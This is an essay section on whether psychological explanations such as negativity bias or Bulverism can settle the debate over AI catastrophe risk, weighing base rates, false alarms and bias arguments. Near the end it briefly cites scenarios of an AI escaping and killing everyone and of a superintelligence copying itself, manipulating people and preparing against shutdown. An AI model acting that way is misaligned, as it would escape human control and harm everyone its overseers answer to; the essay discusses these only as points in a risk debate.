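Anders Sandberg, who researches threats to humanity, made fuller use of a similar example in *Don't Worry*. In 1940 *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article assuring readers that uranium research would not blow up New York. French physicists had started a chain reaction, but it died out because the neutrons were moving too fast to split enough further atoms. The physicists warned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was probably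 true in general. The Manhattan Project began two years later. Engineers built a reactor by slowing the neutrons down, and a bomb by using material that fast neutrons could split.

Sandberg explained that the experiment was sound, but that it supported a general reassurance only if nobody could change the conditions. He thought many people make the same mistake when they say that AI is safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or do serious harm. Whether engineers can make AI reliable enough to do either is a question about AI that people can investigate.

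### What the critics can answer

A critic can fairly object that Sandberg and Alexander chose their examples, and that a list of ignored warnings is no better as a sample than a list of false alarms. Nuclear physics also has examples for the other side. Some physicists wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Los Alamos produced a report on the question in 1946, but no bomb has done so.

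The critics can also object that replies like Alexander's would protect any prophet of doom. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and predicts that he never will. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

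Alexander tried to deal with this problem in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* by describing a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never said that any particular dose would kill, so the earlier warnings were not failed predictions.

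A false alarm should reduce trust in a forecaster more when the forecaster gave the disaster a higher probability. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and one who sees practically none. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the listener should still give the worried forecaster a 35% chance of being right. If that forecaster had said 20% a year, the figure should be about 0.1%. So a public that gives up on an apocalypse after thirty years is right if the forecast was 20% a year and too hasty if it was 2%. Yudkowsky's claim about 2010 had a deadline and failed, so people should trust him somewhat less. But this method can't reduce trust in someone who gives neither a date nor a probability, and the critics are right to ask for one or the other.

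Alexander also accepted that his defence works only where the danger grows, as it does with a rising dose of a drug. It doesn't excuse someone who announces before every election that the winner will abolish democracy. He compared AI to the drug because he thought AI must eventually become powerful. But every drug is toxic at some dose, while people disagree about whether AI becomes catastrophic at any level of power, so he assumed part of what he needed to show.

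The forum post *Memetic Judo #1* points out that if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so people looking back will always find that such predictions failed. This makes the record of failed predictions weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't explain away the failed predictions of famine and collapse, because those events would have left plenty of witnesses.

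Some predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor counted pollution among the false apocalypses, but he also described how wealthy countries required cleaner industry in the 1970s and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It is hard to say whether such cases were false alarms or successful warnings.

The closest thing to a systematic count of false alarms covers regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms in health and the environment. They concluded that only four were false alarms: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

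Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier publication of the same count. He argued that under its criteria a risk could be labelled "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, which could explain why so few false alarms turned up. The definition of a false alarm also required a government to have acted, so it left out the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which most people would call a false alarm. Because the researchers began with alleged false alarms, they couldn't say what share of all warnings are false.

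### Which past cases resemble AI

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, and then adjust it for the particular case. So the critics are right to begin with the past. But AI belongs to several kinds of event with very different base rates, and even a perfect count of past events would require someone to decide which ones to include.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several comparisons and worked out what each would imply about the chance that AI much more capable than people causes human extinction within fifty years. These are some of his weighted averages:

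| Comparison | Implied chance of extinction | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | An AI could pursue goals, unlike an asteroid |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | It extrapolates from much smaller incidents |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | No invention has yet caused extinction, so the starting assumption matters a great deal |
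| The arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The row for inventions is the closest to the argument from failed prophecies, and its figure depends heavily on how inventions are counted. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, if *n* threatening inventions have not caused an extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6%, while grouping them into seven broad kinds gives about 6%. Having survived every invention so far is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming.

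Freitas-Groff combined the comparisons in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He called the exercise rough and noted that most of the comparisons don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. Some people object that each side will pick the comparison it likes, which is known as "reference-class tennis". He replied that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low number. In his figures, the risk is higher the more AI resembles the arrival of humans among other animals.

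Treating AI as one more technology isn't entirely reassuring either. According to *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, agriculture worsened people's health for about ten thousand years, and industrialisation harmed many of those who lived through its early decades. The essay's examples aren't a fair sample, because agriculture and industry inspired its thesis and the rest came from a chatbot that was asked a leading question. Humanity survived both changes, which supports the critics on extinction, though not on smaller harms.

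The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates altogether, describing them in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* as speculation disguised as measurement. If they are right, people who warn of AI catastrophe can't use Freitas-Groff's 1 in 6, and critics can't use the failed prophecies to show that the chance is tiny, because both estimates require past cases similar enough to AI to base a number on.

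## The reply that explaining a belief does not refute it

The third reply to the critics is that people can fear AI catastrophe for bad reasons and still be right, so finding the psychological cause of their fear does not settle whether AI is dangerous. The best-known statement of this point is "Bulverism", an essay in *God in the Dock* that C. S. Lewis wrote in defence of Christianity. According to a publication history that a reader added to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, a short version appeared in a magazine in March 1941, and Lewis read a longer one to an Oxford debating club in February 1944.

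### Ezekiel Bulver and the bank balance

Lewis named the habit after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At age five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concluded that nobody needs to refute an opponent, only to assume the opponent is wrong and explain the mistake. But the father's claim about triangles is true regardless of why he made it.

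Lewis's rule was that people must show that someone is wrong before they explain why. Suppose a man does his accounts and decides that he has a large bank balance, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can find out only by checking the arithmetic. The man's psychology matters only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case it may help to explain the error.

Lewis also showed how easily each side can attribute the other's belief to a motive. People dismissed Christianity on the grounds that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. He replied that modern people have every reason to persuade themselves that the morality they reject has no eternal basis. Neither remark helps anyone decide whether Christianity is true. Likewise, a critic can say that people who warn about AI enjoy feeling important, and those people can answer that the critic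 would rather not think about dying.

Lewis also asked followers of Freud and Marx, who traced other people's beliefs to hidden wishes or class interests, whether such influences discredit every belief or only some. If they discredit every belief, they discredit Freud's and Marx's theories too. If they discredit only some, people need a way to tell which, and Lewis thought the only way was to check the reasoning. Negativity bias raises the same difficulty because everyone is prone to it. Pinker's claim that false alarms can set off arms races is itself a warning about a bad outcome, so negativity bias would count against it too.

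Critics can find some support in the essay, however. Lewis thought a belief was worthless if it came entirely from causes and not from reasons. If a critic could show this about someone's fear of AI, the fear would be unsupported, although it could still be correct by luck. But the critic would have to show that the person's stated reasons made no difference, which is hard to do without examining them.

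The bank balance is also an unusually easy case, because the friend can check the sum. Lewis wrote that the friend could never reach any conclusion by examining the man's state of mind, but this goes too far. If the friend can't see the accounts and knows that the man always thinks he is richer than he is, the friend should trust his claim less. Many people are in this position when they judge claims about AI.

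### Yudkowsky's warning about his own subject

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the source of most of the experiments behind the first reply, ends with a warning against misusing them. He wrote that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will seem to fit at least one psychological error. Psychologists have named so many biases that a critic can nearly always find one that fits. He therefore told readers who suspect someone of bias to begin by "demolishing their consequential factual errors", and asked why the psychology would matter if there were no such errors.

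He gave the example of a novel where an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reviewer might call it apocalyptic and attribute it to the author's inability to cope with a complex technological society. That could be fair criticism of a novel, but anyone who wants to know the yearly chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record. He made the same complaint about the writer Joel Garreau, who seemed to find a slow rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a sudden one. How fast machine intelligence will rise is a technical question, which nobody can answer by choosing the story that sounds more moderate.

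Yudkowsky supported his warning with experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students put more time and effort into attacking the arguments they disliked. After reading a balanced set of arguments, they held their original views more strongly. These effects were larger among students who felt strongly to begin with and among those who knew more about politics, since the knowledgeable students had more material for counterarguments.

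He concluded that his own chapter could harm its readers. Someone who learns about a new bias and looks for it only in opponents has another way to avoid changing their mind. Students arguing about gun control aren't AI researchers, but the effects were largest among students who knew a great deal and cared strongly, as people on both sides of the AI dispute often do.

Some accusations of bias are easier to test than others. A critic who says that a forecaster has been misled by a detailed story has to point to the doubtful details, which the two can then debate. Calling the forecaster a pessimist gives them nothing to examine. A critic who suspects negativity bias could do better by naming the benefits or safeguards that the forecast leaves out.

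### Alexander's objections and exceptions

Scott Alexander made a broader case against bias arguments in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, a 2019 post on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex. He began by observing that anyone can find a bias to explain either side of any question. People might favour a moon colony because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose one because they dislike new technology. Alexander could accuse himself of a conservative bias as a well-off white man, or of a liberal one as an atheist psychiatrist in San Francisco.

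People also notice the biases against their own side far more than those in its favour. In one study, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched a video about the conflict that was meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other side.

It is also often unclear whom to trust less. Alexander imagined King Edward of England debating a Jew about whether to expel the country's Jews. The Jew has far more at stake, but it would be perverse to discount his opinion for that reason. In other cases, the person with more at stake also knows more. An employee of an AI company may have a financial stake in the technology and may also have seen systems that outsiders haven't.

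Alexander's last complaint was that a person accused of bias can't do anything useful with the accusation. Suppose someone tells him that he holds an opinion only because of the liberal Jewish circles he grew up in. He thinks it over, and the opinion still seems right. He could drop it anyway, keep it and feel guilty, or make a similar accusation in return, but none of these would bring anyone closer to the truth.

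He allowed several exceptions, and they are useful for deciding when a charge of bias about AI is fair:

- **The information is surprising.** A reader may not know that a drug's maker paid for the study that found it effective. Exxon's funding of the bird study is a real example. By contrast, nearly everyone in the AI dispute has heard that people dwell on bad news.
- **Someone has measured the bias.** Alexander's example was a finding that 90% of social scientists belonged to one party. For AI, the best measurements are scored forecasts. Lifland discounted the views of AI safety researchers without such a measurement, and the discount didn't make him more accurate.
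- **A less biased source exists.** People can turn from a drug company's studies to independent ones. This is harder with AI catastrophe, because most people who have studied it closely chose to do so, and people who haven't studied it know less.
- **The charge comes from a trusted friend.** A friend who raises it privately, and wants to find the truth, deserves a hearing.
- **People are examining themselves.** Alexander suspected that he was biased against communism because many communists he had met were nasty. He responded by reading more communist books and looking for good communist arguments.

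Someone who fears AI could follow his example by looking for the best case that it is safe, and someone who dismisses the fear could do the reverse. This is more useful than simply adjusting one's estimate, because it may turn up facts they had missed.

### What a biased warning is worth

Bias matters most when a listener has to take someone's word for something. Suppose again that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If a habitual worrier would sound the alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, the alarm should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13%.

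If the listener then learns that the worrier would have sounded the alarm just as often whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should go back to 10%. This drop only cancels the effect of the warning, though it may feel like evidence that the danger is smaller.

The worrier's silence would be more informative than a warning. In 1,000 such cases, the worrier would keep quiet about 20 of the 100 real dangers and 360 of the 900 imaginary ones, so silence should lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 5%. A habitual sceptic is more informative when raising an alarm. If a sceptic would warn about 20% of real dangers and only 2% of imaginary ones, a warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%.

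Weak warnings can also add up. If ten worriers of the first kind reached their views independently and all warned of danger, the listener should raise their estimate from 10% to about 66%. If they had all copied one person, the estimate should rise only to 13%, the same as for one warning. A bias shared by all ten wouldn't make their warnings worthless, because the calculation already allows for their many false alarms. But if the same alarming article could prompt all of them to give a warning, the listener should count them as fewer than ten independent warnings.

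Someone who can follow the direct arguments has less need of this. Once the friend has checked the man's accounts, the man's optimism no longer matters. A government minister who can't judge claims about machine learning has to rely on experts, and needs to know what might sway them. Most people can follow some of the arguments and have to take others on trust.

Even a careful reader can't ignore bias entirely. Yudkowsky pointed out that readers of a paper on a possible catastrophe trust its writers not to have looked harder for mistakes when the equations gave an answer they disliked. A reader can check every argument in the paper and still not know whether the writers left others out. So a suspicion of bias is a good reason to look for missing arguments, or to read someone with the opposite bias.

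### How those who warn explain the sceptics

People who warn of AI catastrophe use psychological explanations too. *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, by the AI researcher David Krueger, gave one in New Scientist in April 2023. Before 2012, Krueger had assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were "cultural and historical", nearly the words Pinker had used about the fear itself. Several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing, he wrote, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant.

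Krueger based this on his own experience, not a survey, so a critic could reasonably doubt it. But he also gave direct arguments. He pointed out that humans had used their intelligence to outcompete other species for resources and had driven many of them extinct, and that AI might do the same to humans. He also thought many people would use a system that had a 99% chance of making them enormously rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. If a hundred people each took such a gamble independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A reader can examine whether AI will present anyone with such a choice, and whether the risk would be as high as 1%, without knowing anything about Krueger.

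The word "denialism" is closer to pure Bulverism. Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, wrote in Big Think that critics of AI were going through the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their intellectual supremacy to machines. Richard Stevens objected in January 2026, in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, that denialism means rejecting well-established facts, while denial is a common reaction to distress. Rosenberg had moved from one to the other and named none of the people he was describing. Stevens also complained that the label turns readers against critics before they hear the criticism.

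That quarrel was about how fast AI was improving, not about catastrophe. The results of 2026 have shown that Rosenberg was right that rapid progress would continue, but the theory about grief added no support for that conclusion. Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute and has written in support of intelligent design, but this has no bearing on whether he was right about the label.

The first reply to the critics, that bias makes people underestimate catastrophe, is also a psychological explanation of what other people believe. Using it only to cancel the charge that bias inflates the fear doesn't break Lewis's rule. Lewis did much the same when he reversed the remark about comfortable clergymen. Concluding from it that the danger must be greater than calm people think would break the rule.

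Explaining other people's calm is also fair when someone has offered that calm as evidence. If a critic argues that AI can't be very dangerous because most researchers aren't worried, Krueger's account is a relevant answer. If researchers would have been unworried whether or not AI was dangerous, their lack of worry is weak evidence about the danger. But this doesn't answer researchers who have studied the arguments and give reasons for rejecting them.

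### When the danger is real and people are also biased

A debate on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI write, tested whether someone can take both the danger of AI and the psychology behind the fear seriously. It began in 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post by a member called Valentine, who thought there was "a real concern" about AI but found the desperate tone of the discussion suspicious. Valentine suggested that many of the people involved might carry pain from early infancy, before they had words for it, and express it by describing the world as horrifying. Others would respond with their own horror, and everyone would become more frightened.

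Valentine wasn't committed to the theory's details and conceded that it was hard to disprove. But the theory didn't require the danger to be imaginary, since people in distress could also have found a real problem. They might then describe it for emotional effect and misjudge how bad it was. Valentine suggested that the community should stop and reconsider if catastrophe still seemed imminent in January 2028, much as it had in 2025.

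Several people objected to the choice of 2028. One said that most forecasters he knew who expected powerful AI fairly soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't contradict their forecasts. Another pointed out that slow progress would be evidence that powerful AI was further away, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it would be when it came. Valentine accepted that 2028 was a poor choice, and asked what people should expect to see if emotional distress was driving the discussion.

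One commenter proposed a test of Valentine's theory. Predicting when powerful AI will arrive is exciting and frightening, but he thought it received more attention than its importance to safety justified. He considered interpretability, the technical study of what happens inside AI systems, important but not emotionally appealing. Spending too much time on predicting dates would therefore support the theory, while putting a lot of work into interpretability would count against it. He had the impression that the theory fitted a majority of people involved in AI safety, and that the rest were mostly thinking about strategy.

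This is a better approach than calling people pessimists, since someone could count what people work on. But the commenter's figure was a guess. The test also depends on knowing how much attention dates deserve, and people who disagree about the danger will disagree about that too. If he was right about the majority, that would be a reason to give their alarm less weight, but it would not affect the arguments of the others.

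Another commenter believed that a single insight might close at least half the remaining gap to AI that matches people across most tasks. He had specific ideas in mind but refused to describe them, in case someone used them. Valentine replied that he couldn't tell an honest report from an idea that had spread because it was frightening, so he would treat the claim as a "maybe" and mostly ignore it. A third person complained that others could refute the idea if the commenter explained it. There may be good reasons to keep a dangerous idea secret, but a listener who can't examine the argument has only the speaker's word for it, so it is fair to ask about the speaker's biases.

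### Answering the critics without psychology

Researchers can also examine the critics' arguments without considering the critics' psychology. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) took three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews and wrote each as numbered premises and a conclusion. They considered it of little or no relevance who had made the arguments.

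The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, partly by attracting investment and letting technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT explained it better. They noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy, they added, have usually played down the dangers of their products, so it is less obvious that AI executives would talk about extinction to sell theirs. A few laws can't show that present harms lost no attention, and the researchers accepted that there could be some distraction. But this argument is about priorities, so it could be right even if the danger were real.

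Another argument was that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so people should work on those and needn't devote many resources to scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues replied that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance. They added that if critics name particular failings, people may have to study the worst scenarios to learn how to correct those failings.

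The remaining argument was that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's version was that nobody has to build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answered that a superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere, manipulate people and prepare for any attempt to shut it down. They thought the best chance to intervene was before anyone built one, but this would require developers to recognise the danger and agree to stop. When an open letter asked the leading AI companies to pause in 2023, none of them did.

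Part of that answer relies on defining a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion. A critic who doubts that such a machine is possible will not be convinced, but the disagreement is then about what machines can do. Schmidt, who had earlier dismissed the danger, was calling AI an existential risk by 2023, mainly because people might misuse it. His change of mind carries more weight than another warning from a habitual worrier, but it does not show what was wrong with his earlier argument.

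Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. Readers may not expect this connection, so by Alexander's standard it is fair to mention it. They may want to examine the paper's case against the critics more closely because of it, but the premises are numbered, so they can check each one without trusting Uuk.
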